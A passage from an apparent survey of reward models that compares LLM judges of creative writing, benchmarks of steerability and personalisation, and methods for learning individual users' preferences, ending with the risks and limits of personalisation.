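A critique that gets three points right, omits one and misstates one scores 6 / (6 + 1 + 2), or 0.67. Misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. The judge receives 1 plus a multiple of q when its verdict is correct and nothing when it is wrong, so a good critique earns no reward if it ends in the wrong choice. If every attempt at a pair fails, the judge tries once more using the helper's notes, which don't reveal which answer people preferred. The helper is needed only during training.

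The table shows what this did for a judge built on Gemma 3 12B.

| Training | LitBench | WQ-Arena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 59.6% |
| Reward for correct verdicts only | 66.7% | 61.9% |
| EnGRICH | 69.6% | 65.2% |

Rewarding only correct verdicts did not improve the judge's performance on Reddit stories, even though the training data included some of LitBench's training pairs. Also checking its critiques raised its scores by about three points on each test. In a separate comparison on general requests, removing the reward for good critiques raised the share of correct verdicts with unreliable reasoning from 17% to 26%.

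These gains are useful, but they don't show that a judge of style has to write out its reasoning. UltraRM-13B, an older scalar model, scored 69.8% on LitBench, slightly above the best EnGRICH judge, but only 59.1% on the expert judgements. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well reward models handle differing preferences, a scalar Skywork model scored 67.7% on writing tasks and a generative one 62.4%. The paper suggests that variations in phrasing and layout in long answers may distract generative models. Qwen3-32B gained 2.3 points from reasoning in the tests by Chen and colleagues, but that is within sampling error for 263 pairs. Among the 14 judges that Ying and colleagues tested, reasoning ability had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.08).

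### Criteria that experts don't state or keep

Training a judge on human critiques assumes that people can explain their preferences. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* with nine experts who had scored business proposals that AI systems generated from patents. Like stories, the proposals had to be judged on qualities such as originality. The researchers asked the experts about their backgrounds, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for the scores they gave several example proposals. They then tried to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce each expert's scores exactly.

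Without any adaptation, the model matched one expert's scores 33.8% of the time and another's 2.3%. Fine-tuning it on a few of an expert's own scores raised accuracy from 9.4% to 45.9% for one expert, but made almost no difference for the expert whose scoring was already closest to the model's.

Lin and colleagues also used *model editing*, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's parameters. When they gave the model an expert's stated criteria as well as the expert's background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, in one case by 13 points, and rose for only one. Adding the experts' reasoning about examples also gave worse results than background alone for seven experts. A larger model might have made better use of these explanations, but the result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that written criteria rarely helped judges of creative writing.

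The difficulty also depended on the quality being scored. With editing, the model matched the experts' scores for technical validity 36.4% of the time, but their scores for innovativeness only 4.1%. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20% of the time, so the model probably scored innovativeness by a consistent standard that differed from the experts'.

The stated criteria may not have helped because the experts wrote them after scoring the proposals. Their standards may have changed by then, or they may have been justifying choices they had made by feel. When experts scored some proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 37.5% rose by a point and 25% fell by a point. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the sample could have been as small as eight scores.

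If those rates held more widely, they would also affect preference pairs. Suppose an expert scores one piece of writing a point above another, the smallest gap that WritingPreferenceBench accepts, and each score later shifts independently at these rates. The expert would still prefer the same piece about 67% of the time, score the two equally 23% of the time, and reverse the preference 9% of the time.

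## Whether reward models use the context they are given

When a request or an attached profile identifies the asker, a wrong ranking is a failure of the reward model rather than a result of missing information about the asker. *Steerability* is the extent to which a reward model correctly changes its ranking when given new context. Adding context to an ordinary test is a poor way to measure it, because the model's default ranking may already be correct for that context. For example, a model that favours the plain answer about paracetamol by default will rank the answers correctly for a patient even if it ignores the word "patient", so only the doctor's version of the request tests whether it uses the context.

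### Two contexts for the same pair of answers

In Reasonable Preference Reversal, a 2024 test by Pitis and colleagues, each pair of responses comes with two contexts that call for opposite rankings, so a reward model can't rely on a default ranking. One request is for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C, fibre and the invention of Hawaiian pizza in Canada, while the other covers sales and supply chains.

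The context is either a *criterion* or a *scenario*. A criterion states what the response should contain, such as nutritional facts and history, or the effect on the food industry. A scenario describes the asker, here a student with a nutrition project or one preparing for a business competition. GPT-4 Turbo generated the dataset, and the table includes a small human check.

| Reward model | No context | With a criterion | With a scenario |
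|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3% | 87.6% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| Mistral RM after fine-tuning | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| People (100 pairs of each kind) | – | 97% | 95% |

Every model gained from context, but criteria helped more than scenarios. A criterion comes close to describing the right response, so a model could choose correctly just by matching words. With a scenario, the model has to infer what a nutrition student needs, much as it does when a request mentions a liver ward. GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8% on scenarios, but a model would score 75% if it followed the context on only half of the requests and kept its default ranking on the other half.

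The fine-tuned model learned from about 34,000 examples from the new dataset's training set and UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Its 21-point gain on scenarios came partly from familiarity, because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training and test examples in the same way. On Multifaceted Bench, a test made from other researchers' data, the same training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%, still the best result of the nine models. GPT-4 Turbo scored 64.0%. Since a 7-billion-parameter model could learn to do better, much of the original model's trouble with context came from its training.

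How much a reward model gains from context depends on how informative that context is. Pitis and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned model on 1,000 votes from the arena website, which had no record of why users preferred one answer. The model agreed with 77.2% of the votes. Agreement rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 supplied a context guessed from the request and the two responses. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 had also seen the vote, but a context written that way could reveal which response the user chose.

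### Defaults that persist

Pitis and colleagues ran a blunter test on the same votes by adding an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, which should reverse a model's usual ranking. UltraRM agreed with 77.1% of the votes without the instruction and 71.9% with it, whereas following it fully would have cut agreement to about 23%. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 72.0% to 39.3%, much closer to a full reversal. The fine-tuned Mistral model dropped from 77.2% to 51.8%, so even after training on reversed preferences it only partly followed the instruction.

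An instruction to prefer bad answers has little practical use and is unlike anything in normal training data. But the same tendency to keep usual preferences despite instructions would affect a user with an unusual but reasonable request, and there is evidence of it with ordinary criteria too.

*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models judge text, images, video, audio and 3D objects against stated criteria. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled 3,725 comparisons. One criterion, for a picture of an owl-like character, asks for a symmetrical face. When models could also call a tie, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 66.5%, although it was not tested on the two audio tasks. Models averaged 67% on text responses and 35% on generated audio, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options.

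The researchers then asked models to choose without any criterion, and separated the comparisons where the criterion supported that default choice from those where it conflicted. With the criterion, accuracy on the conflicting comparisons was 18.5% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26.3% lower for GPT-4o-mini. An average over all comparisons hides this weakness because some users want what the model already favours.

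Ordinary preference training may make the problem worse. Jin and colleagues started with MiniCPM-o-2.6, a chat model that followed the stated criterion on 74.0% of text pairs, excluding ties. After training on general preference pairs, that figure fell to 62.3%. Adding training pairs with written criteria raised it to 85.8%. In general preference data, the label never depends on a stated criterion, so a model can fit the data without learning to use one. Some of the initial drop could come from a change in method, since the chat model compared both responses in writing, while the trained versions scored each response separately.

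### One relevant line among two hundred

The contexts in these tests are short and contain only relevant text. A real user's profile would include many facts irrelevant to a given request. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) simulated such profiles with answers from the World Values Survey, an international survey on topics such as religion, family, politics and trust.

The test's 288 user profiles combine the values of 18 respondents, chosen for their different combinations of values, with 16 sets of style preferences. About 200 statements, based on the respondent's answers, represent each person's values. The style preferences specify whether the user wants answers that are long or short, hard or easy to read, confident or tentative, and warm or cold. GPT-4o wrote answers with opposing stances to 24 questions and rewrote them in the different styles. With four style contrasts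 and six kinds of comparison for each, the test has 288 × 24 × 4 × 6 = 165,888 pairs.

One question is "Should I believe in God?" One answer presents faith as a source of strength, while the other gives equal space to people who find meaning in relationships, hobbies or secular philosophy. One user's profile included the line "God is not important in my life" among statements about immigration, neighbours, trade unions and the World Bank. GPT-4.1-Mini picked the religious answer for this user. When prompted to reason step by step first, it cited that line and picked the other answer.

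Ghate and colleagues tested six models. Without a profile, the best one scored 42%, which is below chance, so its default preferences differed from the simulated users' preferences more often than they matched. With the full profile, its accuracy rose to about 75%. With only the relevant lines of the profile, its accuracy was above 99%, which suggests that the main difficulty is identifying which lines are relevant.

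However, the 99% is partly a result of how the researchers selected conversations. They kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose the preferred response every time from the relevant lines alone. This filter removed questions that would have been hard even with a short profile, so the 25-point gap probably overstates how much of the difficulty on real requests comes from searching a long profile.

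Some of the gap may also come from profiles that contain conflicting views. The user who considers God unimportant also wants children to learn religious faith and agrees that the only acceptable religion is their own. The answer key follows the survey answer matched to the question. A model that weighed the whole profile could reasonably be less sure of that answer, and a person who knew this user might be too. The three annotators judged 98.6% of a sample acceptable, but they were rating whether each answer expressed the intended stance and style, not predicting what someone with the full profile would choose.

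Written reasoning helped some models use the values in a profile. It added 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 2 to 4 for Qwen-2.5-7B, but nothing for Llama-3.1-8B or Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini ran with its thinking mode off and limited output length, which may explain its result. The two scalar models were both from Skywork, whose models lead many of the usual tests, but the better one scored about 45% without a profile and 63% with a full one. All six models were small or fast ones available in 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may be much better at finding the relevant line in a profile.

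### What the models favour by default

Since the answers differ in known ways, Ghate and colleagues could also measure what each model chose without a profile. All six models leaned towards secular answers, such as those that gave God little importance or showed low national pride. They also tended to favour self-expression and quality of life over economic and physical security. Their choices differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted.

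These leanings had a modest effect when the models had a profile, with accuracy only 1 to 2 points higher for simulated users with secular values. But a reward model without profiles would have nothing to counteract them. If two policies gave equally accurate answers to a religious user's question, the more secular answer would tend to earn the higher reward.

The models also favoured answers that were long, formal and hard to read, although Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly preferred short ones. According to the paper's summary, reward models also favour confident language, but the detailed results report this specifically only for GPT-4.1-Mini.

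A user's style preferences can also conflict with their values. For example, a user who doesn't believe in God may want a short answer when the shorter of two answers is the religious one. When the prompt didn't say which should come first, the models favored the answer that matched the user's style preferences more often than the one that matched their values, by an average of 32.8 points (about 66% to 34%, if the two shares add up to 100%). The largest gap was 46.6 points, for Skywork's Qwen-based model.

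Style still won when Ghate and colleagues repeated the comparison with four statements of each kind, at least one of them about a relevant value. So the earlier result wasn't only because four style statements were easier to find than one value statement among 200. Another explanation is that the style differences are much more obvious. The long answers averaged 218 words and the short ones 49, while the answers express values indirectly, and some of the "misaligned" ones are merely more neutral. A fair comparison would need differences in style and values that people find equally noticeable.

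It is also unclear whether the user's values should always take priority. When the prompt doesn't rank the user's preferences, the benchmark counts the answer that matches their values as correct. Someone asking about God might care more about an answer's stance than its length, but a user who finds long, difficult prose unreadable gets little from an answer written that way, even if it shares their views.

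### Requests written to fit each answer

Many users never fill in a profile, but they often say what they need. *RMGAP*, from May 2026, tests whether reward models use this kind of context from the request. It has 1,097 sets of four responses that cover the same content in different styles. The styles vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, with five levels of each. Any two styles in a set differ by at least eight levels in total across these five attributes.

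A language model then looked at all four responses and wrote a request to suit each one, without naming the style. In a set on armed robbery, one request is from someone preparing legal documents who needs a precise definition, and its matching response is formal and two sentences long. Another is from someone planning a safety workshop for teenagers, and its response is long, chatty and full of examples.

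As in the pineapple test, a reward model that gives the four responses the same default ranking for every request scores no better than chance. Its top-ranked response is the intended one for only one of the four requests, so it picks the right response 25% of the time. Across the four requests, the intended response beats three, two, one and none of its rivals, which makes 6 wins in 12 comparisons, or 50%. A model can score above these levels only by using the request.

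The test covers 24 reward models, counting each way of prompting the same language model as a separate reward model. The highest pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. A different model had the highest accuracy on picking the best of four, at 49.27%.

| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
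| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, asked if each response is good | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3-235B, marking each out of ten | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, marking each out of ten | 52.51% | 29.15% | 42.26% |

A reward model that scores 70% on pairs should score about 47% on sets of four under the bell-curve estimate, so the paper's figures of 70% and 49% reflect roughly the same level of skill. The paper instead treats the drop as a sign that choosing among several responses is a further difficulty.

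Model size made less difference than the scoring method. Qwen3-235B has over 30 times as many parameters as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the table, but it scored only 3 points higher on pairs and 5.5 higher on sets of four. Both large models did much worse when they marked each response separately out of ten, probably because whole-number marks often tie and the test counts a tie as a failure. This would also explain why several small models that gave marks out of ten scored below 50% on pairs.

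Skywork's model did best on the chat and safety requests, judging about 73% of pairs correctly, and worst on reasoning, at 65.9%. The reasoning requests are mathematical and programming problems, and the responses are all correct and differ only in how they explain the solution. A reward model that mostly checks correctness therefore has little basis for choosing between them. The paper suggests a different explanation, that such responses leave less room for differences in style, which would make the task harder for anyone.

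### The same need in other words

*RMGAP* also includes two paraphrases of every request. The person with the legal documents might be "preparing" them in one version and "drafting" them in another, and the ranking of the responses shouldn't change. A model passes only if it ranks all four responses in the same order for the original request and both paraphrases.

Skywork's model passed on 58% of requests, while Qwen3-235B passed on only 16% when it ranked the four responses together, although the two models were almost equally accurate. An unstable ranking could matter in training because a trivial change in the request might change the reward the policy gets for the same response.

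The test is strict, however, because even swapping the third and fourth responses counts as a failure. The top choice could be the same more often than these figures suggest. Random rankings would match across all three wordings in only one of 576 (24 × 24) requests. The paper's set-up also shuffles the four responses before a model ranks them together, so some of the inconsistency of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 may come from the order in which they saw the responses. Keeping that order fixed would separate its effect from that of the wording.

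Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy. The reward model with fixed scores would be consistent on every request, because it ignores the request. Two implicit reward models were consistent on 56% and 59% of requests but ranked only about 55% of pairs correctly. Their rankings may have been fairly stable because the request had little influence on them.

The labels are the main weakness of *RMGAP*. Language models wrote the requests and responses, and two other models checked that they matched, with GPT-5.1 settling disagreements. People inspected a fifth of the test, but this is a weaker check than having them choose among the four responses without knowing which was intended. Their choices would give a ceiling for the reward models' scores. People might also reject the intended response. Someone preparing a criminal case, for instance, might want the wording of the statute and find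 a two-sentence definition useless.

DeepSeek-V3.2 was one of the two models that checked whether each request favoured its intended response. But when it ranked the four responses without being told which was intended, it put the intended one first only 47% of the time. This suggests that some matches are not obvious, and makes it unlikely that a reward model could score 100%. It doesn't prove that the labels are wrong, because approving a match is easier than finding one.

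### Past choices as context

A user's past choices can also serve as context. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had it label their test pairs as each user would. They then gave GPT-4 Turbo 2 to 32 of each user's labelled comparisons and asked it to infer a profile, which they passed to their fine-tuned reward model.

| Information about the user | Average accuracy |
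|---|---|
| None | 52.8% |
| Profile inferred from 2 comparisons | 63.7% |
| Profile inferred from 8 comparisons | 69.6% |
| Profile inferred from 32 comparisons | 76.2% |
| The original profile | 80.3% |

With 32 comparisons, the inferred profile gave 85% of the benefit of the original one. For the user whose tastes differed most from the model's defaults, accuracy rose from 31.3% to 76.4%, so the model was reversing many of its rankings. For another user, though, 32 comparisons raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%, and even the original profile raised it only to 67.2%. These users are also simpler than real people, since one language model invented them, made their choices and inferred their profiles.

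Developers often put a user's past comparisons directly into the reward model's prompt instead of a written profile. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained this way use the labels showing which response the user chose. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history without changing the responses. The new history describes someone with the opposite tastes, so the model's ranking should usually reverse on questions of taste. Of the predictions that were correct before the swap, only 14% changed.

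The models did use the history. On one dataset, adding it raised a Qwen-based model's accuracy on its training pairs from 48.4% to 97.1%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models relied on clues other than the user's choices, such as the questions the user had asked before. If doctors in the training data ask about drug interactions, a model can learn to score technical answers higher for them without using their past choices. It would then misjudge answers for a doctor who prefers plain ones. Prompts that drew attention to the labels showing which answers a user chose didn't help.

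Their proposed remedy makes the labels impossible to overlook. Instead of leaving the comparisons in the prompt, it uses each one to adjust a small part of the reward model for that user:

W_new = W + η · v · (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ

W is a matrix of weights inside the model, k_chosen and k_rejected are the model's internal vectors for the two responses, v is a learned direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the step size. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the adjustment, so a history with the opposite preferences moves the weights in the opposite direction. The method's accuracy was up to 5.85 points higher than that of earlier methods.

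Pitis and colleagues' reward model didn't have this difficulty, perhaps because GPT-4 Turbo had already turned the labels into a description of what the user likes. The two studies used different models and data, so a direct test would give one reward model the same 32 comparisons, both as labeled examples and as a description, then swap the labels.

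## Learning one person's preferences from limited evidence

A *personalised reward model* has parameters or inputs specific to one user, so it can score the same answer differently for a patient and a doctor who type the same words. Most people give little evidence of their preferences, often only a handful of choices, while a reward model has billions of parameters. Most methods therefore learn nearly everything from the whole population and fit only a few numbers or a short text to each person.

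### Shared scores with personal weights

One simple design gives each response several scores instead of one and weights them differently for each user:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk · φ_k(x, y)

The φ_k are *basis* scores, which are the same for everyone, and w_uk is the weight that user u puts on the k-th of them. Suppose there are two, one for how easy an answer is to follow and one for clinical detail. The plain answer about paracetamol scores 3 for ease and 1 for detail, and the technical answer scores 1 and 4. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2 for the patient, and 0.2 and 0.8 for the doctor, the totals are

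patient: plain 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, technical 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6

doctor: plain 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, technical 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4

The Bradley-Terry formula turns these into a 73% chance that the patient prefers the plain answer and a 12% chance that the doctor does.

If the two weights always add up to 1, one number, the weight w on ease, describes each user. The plain answer wins when 3w + (1 − w) is greater than w + 4(1 − w), that is, when w is above 0.6. A user's choice between these two answers is evidence about whether their w is above or below 0.6. Other pairs of answers have other thresholds, so a few well-chosen comparisons can narrow the range of w. They can't reveal a taste that neither basis score measures, such as a dislike of bullet points.

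*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the basis scores from data instead of choosing them. It starts from the 4,096 numbers that a Skywork reward model uses to represent each response. It then jointly learns a linear map from those numbers to the basis scores and the weights of every user in the training data, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on each user's own choices. For a new user, it keeps the map fixed and fits only the weights. The approach comes from recommender systems, which predict a person's missing ratings from those of people with similar tastes.

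### What each method needs from a new user

PAL, a method from 2024, gives each user an *ideal point* in the same space as the responses, and a response scores higher the closer it is to that point. Bose and colleagues describe the ideal point as a weighted mix of a few prototype points that all users share. Here too, a new user has to supply some comparisons, which the system uses to fit the weights.

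With variational preference learning, or VPL, there is nothing to fit for a new user. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a second network, the *encoder*, which takes several of a user's labelled pairs and outputs a distribution over a vector z. The reward model then computes r(x, y, z). The two networks train together on

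loss = − average log P(user's choice, given z) + KL(encoder's distribution of z, fixed prior)

The first term is small when z explains the user's choices, and the second discourages the encoder from memorising each user. A new user labels a few pairs, which the encoder processes in one pass. If the resulting distribution is wide, the user's preferences are still uncertain, and the system can request the comparison expected to narrow the distribution most.

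Poddar and colleagues also put limits on the scores, because the scale could differ between users. Comparisons depend only on differences between scores, so one user's scores might range from −1 to 1 and another's from −50 to 50. A policy trained on both would mostly serve the second user.

SynthesizeMe (2025) uses a language model to write a persona of the user from their past choices, then adds it to the judge model's prompt. It also needs some past choices from a new user, but it doesn't have to fit any parameters for them.

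Some methods don't need the user to make any choices. In *PersRM-R1*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score how closely a response matches one or a few samples of the user's writing. They trained it on about 17,200 pairs built from the work of 63 authors. Matching the user's style makes sense for drafting an email in their name, but it may mislead for other requests. A doctor who writes terse notes might still want a readable explanation from a chatbot.

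Bose and colleagues compared three of these methods with a shared Bradley-Terry model. PRISM contains people's ratings of replies to their own messages, and the Reddit data contains paid annotators' choices between summaries of posts.

| Method | PRISM, users in the training data | PRISM, new users | Reddit summaries, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry model | 64.0% | 61.0% | 64.3% |
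| VPL | 64.6% | 58.2% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.8% | 59.0% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.7% |

For new users, VPL and PAL did slightly worse than the shared model on both datasets. LoRe's ten-point lead on PRISM is surprisingly large, given that each new user had supplied fewer than four comparisons on average. On Reddit, LoRe led by only 2.4 points with 50 comparisons per new user, and other researchers have found that a shared model did better than personalised ones on PRISM. LoRe's Reddit lead was 6.2 points when the training data had 100 comparisons per user instead of 150, so some of its advantage may disappear as the shared model gets more data.

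LoRe scored highest on a third test, which used simulated users. For the most varied group of new users, it scored 93.3% after nine comparisons per user, against 86.4% for the shared model. But each simulated user's preferences were a weighted mix of ten reward models' scores, which is exactly the form LoRe assumes.

### A test built from personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular person. The benchmark has 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. Each question has about five criteria based on what that user said they needed. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that follows the criteria and one written to avoid them. For one question about a problem at work, a criterion was communication with a supervisor. The preferred answer encourages a structured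 conversation, while the rejected one focuses on technical matters.

The best score was Gemini 3 Flash's 75.94% on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.36% on the arts and 75.51% on society, though it may have had an advantage because it had written the answers. The best scalar model, InternLM2-7B, nearly matched it on society with 74.95% but scored only 65.97% on the arts.

These scores don't measure how well a model personalises, because the main test gives the reward model only the question and the two answers, without the user's profile. If the right choice depended entirely on personal taste, no model could do better than chance. A score of 76% shows how often general taste agrees with personal criteria, an overlap that Ma and colleagues acknowledge. For example, most people would think it sensible to talk to a supervisor about a problem at work.

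When Gemini 3 Flash received the criteria themselves, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. Better knowledge of the user could therefore add more than 20 points, although the test was easy for Gemini because it had written the preferred answers to fit those same criteria.

Differences in general quality may explain some of the overlap. Five annotators rated every answer from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, preferred answers averaged 4.8 to 4.9 and rejected ones 1.4 to 1.5, depending on the subject. But the rejected answers were also rated less helpful, averaging 4.3 to 4.55 against 4.9 to 5.0, and slightly less factually accurate. This contradicts the paper's claim that the answers differ only in how well they meet personal criteria.

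Style also partly predicts which answer is preferred. A classifier that used only the frequencies of 150 common function words picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Several reward models scored close to that, though unlike the classifier, they hadn't trained on the benchmark's own pairs. Paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so they probably weren't relying much on wording.

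### Turning a history into criteria

In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues did give reward models a profile of ten relevant entries from the user's past questions. Adding these entries directly to the prompt lowered accuracy. Similarly, *PersonaFeedback* (2025) reports that models given retrieved content about a user did no better on personalised tasks than models given no persona.

The entries in such a profile are about other questions, so the reward model has to infer what they imply for this one. Ma and colleagues trained a separate model, the *planner*, to turn the profile and the current question into a list of criteria that the user probably has. When given this list instead of the raw profile, the reward models recovered the lost accuracy and often did better than they had with no profile. This fits the earlier finding that models given only the relevant lines of a profile did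 far better than models given all of it. However, a planner needs its own training data, and this one was trained on over 24,000 questions paired with users' real criteria.

The benchmark also includes VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe, but in adapted form, because it has only one question per user and so no past comparisons to learn from. In the adapted PAL, a network predicts the user's weights from text, and the adapted VPL gets a written description of the user. With the larger of two base models, PAL's accuracy was 49% to 51% without a profile and 52% to 57% with one. These results provide little evidence of how well PAL would do with a set of the user's own choices.

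A benchmark like this is most useful if a reward model that scores well on it also leads to better personalised answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers and to train a small policy, then had a judge model check the results against each user's criteria. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and output quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for training. The correlations were lower for two older sets of personalised comparisons, at 0.03 to 0.14. But with only six models, a random ordering would reach 0.37 or more about one time in four. The least accurate of the six reward models produced the second-best output by both methods.

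### How much knowing the user is worth

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, estimated how much users would gain from personalised answers. Starting from about 115,000 votes on the LMArena website, they fitted a model much like the shared-basis formula, but with basis scores for recognisable features such as accuracy, length, tables, emoji and links. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but an estimated 42% of users prefer one without. An estimated 46% dislike emoji.

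The researchers didn't link votes by the same person. They estimated how the weights vary across the population, then created 1,000 simulated users by drawing weights from that distribution. For 4,916 prompts, they collected an answer from each of ten chatbots. They compared several ways of choosing among these answers against a baseline that always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten on average.

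Choosing the answer that the average user would like best for each prompt had a predicted win rate of 54%. Choosing by both the prompt and the user's own tastes raised this to 65%. On the model's utility scale, the gains were 0.25 and 0.81, so knowing the user accounted for 69% of the larger gain. Part of the gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. When all ten came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, choosing by prompt and user still won 61% of the time.

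Telling one chatbot what the user likes worked about as well as choosing among ten chatbots' answers. The researchers turned each simulated user's strongest preferences into at most four instructions, such as "Do not use any emojis", and added them to the prompt. On a subset of 100 prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro won 68% of the time with these instructions, compared with 65% for choosing among the ten chatbots' ordinary answers. Combining the two methods raised the win rate to 77%. On average, instructions written for one user did not help another.

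The lead of instructions (68%) over choosing among chatbots (65%) depends heavily on links, which produced 42% of the gain from instructions. The model scores a link as valuable to people who like links, even if the link doesn't work. If links were worth nothing, instructions would win 61% of the time and choosing among chatbots 64%. The instructions also came from the same weights that later scored the answers, so the 68% assumes a user who can state their strongest tastes correctly.

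A real system would have to learn the weights. In the simulation, ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between serving the average user and knowing the individual, and forty closed 58%. Forty comparisons also brought the win rate to 60% and recovered 63% of the gain from written instructions.

All these win rates are predictions, since nobody voted on the answers the system chose. Their accuracy also depends on a person's tastes staying the same from one request to the next, and past choices will help less the more those tastes change. When votes aren't linked to the people who cast them, someone who wants a table when comparing phones and plain prose in a letter of condolence can look like two people with different tastes. Fradkin and colleagues let preferences vary with the prompt to some extent, but they point out that their data can't fully separate differences between people from changes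 within one person.

Some evidence suggests that people's tastes don't carry over well from one story game to another. *Rushes* (2026) collects people's choices in interactive story games. Its prediction method was right 38.9% of the time when it had a user's earlier choices from the same game, and 29.1% of the time when it had only their choices from other games. Always predicting the most popular option was right 36.4% of the time across the dataset, so a history from another game may be worse than no history, although the three figures cover different sets of choices.

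### Learning from words and from clicks

Clicks and choices take users almost no effort, but they don't show the users' reasons. A doctor who picks the plain answer about paracetamol may like short answers or may be planning to print it for a patient. The doctor could explain which in one written sentence. They could also state a condition that would take many choices to learn, such as "technical, unless I say it's for a patient".

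Most direct comparisons of the two kinds of evidence come from recommender systems. The traditional method there, *collaborative filtering*, predicts what someone will like from patterns in many people's ratings or clicks. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) found that for users with little history, language models given only a written description of a person's tastes were competitive with collaborative filtering based on items that person had liked.

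Newer results favour text more strongly. In *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026) found that predictions from written profiles were substantially better than collaborative filtering for new users and remained competitive as users' histories grew. Interaction history still helped, as the best predictions combined it with the text and a small table of features that a language model had extracted from the text. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) combines text and interaction data in a working recommender that lets users type requests in ordinary language while it continues to learn from their likes and clicks.

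Text may have a larger advantage for chatbots than for films, because a chatbot's answer is usually new and has no earlier ratings, while a film already has thousands. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) add in *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* that a written profile can move between models and tasks. A list of weights is meaningless without the basis scores it was fitted to. Users can also read and correct a written profile.

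People can't always say what they want, which limits how well text can convey their preferences. When experts who scored business proposals wrote down their criteria, giving those criteria to a model mostly made it worse at predicting their scores. Asking better questions may help. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, a language model interviewed users with open-ended questions, which produced more informative descriptions of what they wanted than the prompts or examples they wrote themselves.

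Another option is to record what people do and why. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) logs which parts of a task an evaluator looked at, in what order and for how long, and then collects written reasons. If the log shows that an evaluator never opened a section on dosage, for example, their written reason about accurate doses deserves less trust. *PERSONAJUDGE* also keeps "neutral" as a valid verdict, whereas many preference datasets drop ties.

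### How far to fit the user

The main objection to personalised reward models is that they reward whatever the user approves of. If a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, the policy will learn to agree more often, and if they approve of only one side of an argument, it will show them less of the other. Commercial pressure could make this worse. As Fradkin and colleagues note, a chatbot company that depends on advertising will weigh its costs against engagement, and people may engage more with answers that please them.

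The estimates from the arena votes give this objection some support, because they imply that 16% of users put no weight on accuracy when everything else about two answers is equal. A system that followed these users' choices exactly would rate an answer with a wrong dose of paracetamol as highly as an otherwise equal answer with the right dose. The 16% is uncertain, though. It assumes that nobody prefers less accurate answers, and the votes fit equally well if 10% of users mildly prefer them. A language model graded the accuracy, so some of these users may only have disagreed with its mistakes. The estimates also don't measure flattery, because none of the features records whether an answer agrees with the user.

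Personalisation can also make ordinary answers worse. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes chatbots working profile details into their answers to neutral questions. When asked "What is the time value of money?", Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a correct definition but added details about the user that the explanation didn't need. A reward model that gives credit for every reference to the profile would encourage this.

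The usual reply is that personalisation can have limits. In a 2024 paper on its benefits and risks, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed that governments and companies set the limits and that users adjust the model's behaviour within them. In the shared-basis formula, a developer could let users' choices determine the weights on length, tone and detail but fix the weight on accuracy for everyone. This protects accuracy only partly, because a strong enough preference for something else can still outweigh it. A stricter method first discards every answer that fails a check applied to all users, then ranks the rest by the user's preferences. The patient and the doctor would get the same maximum dose, with different amounts of clinical detail.

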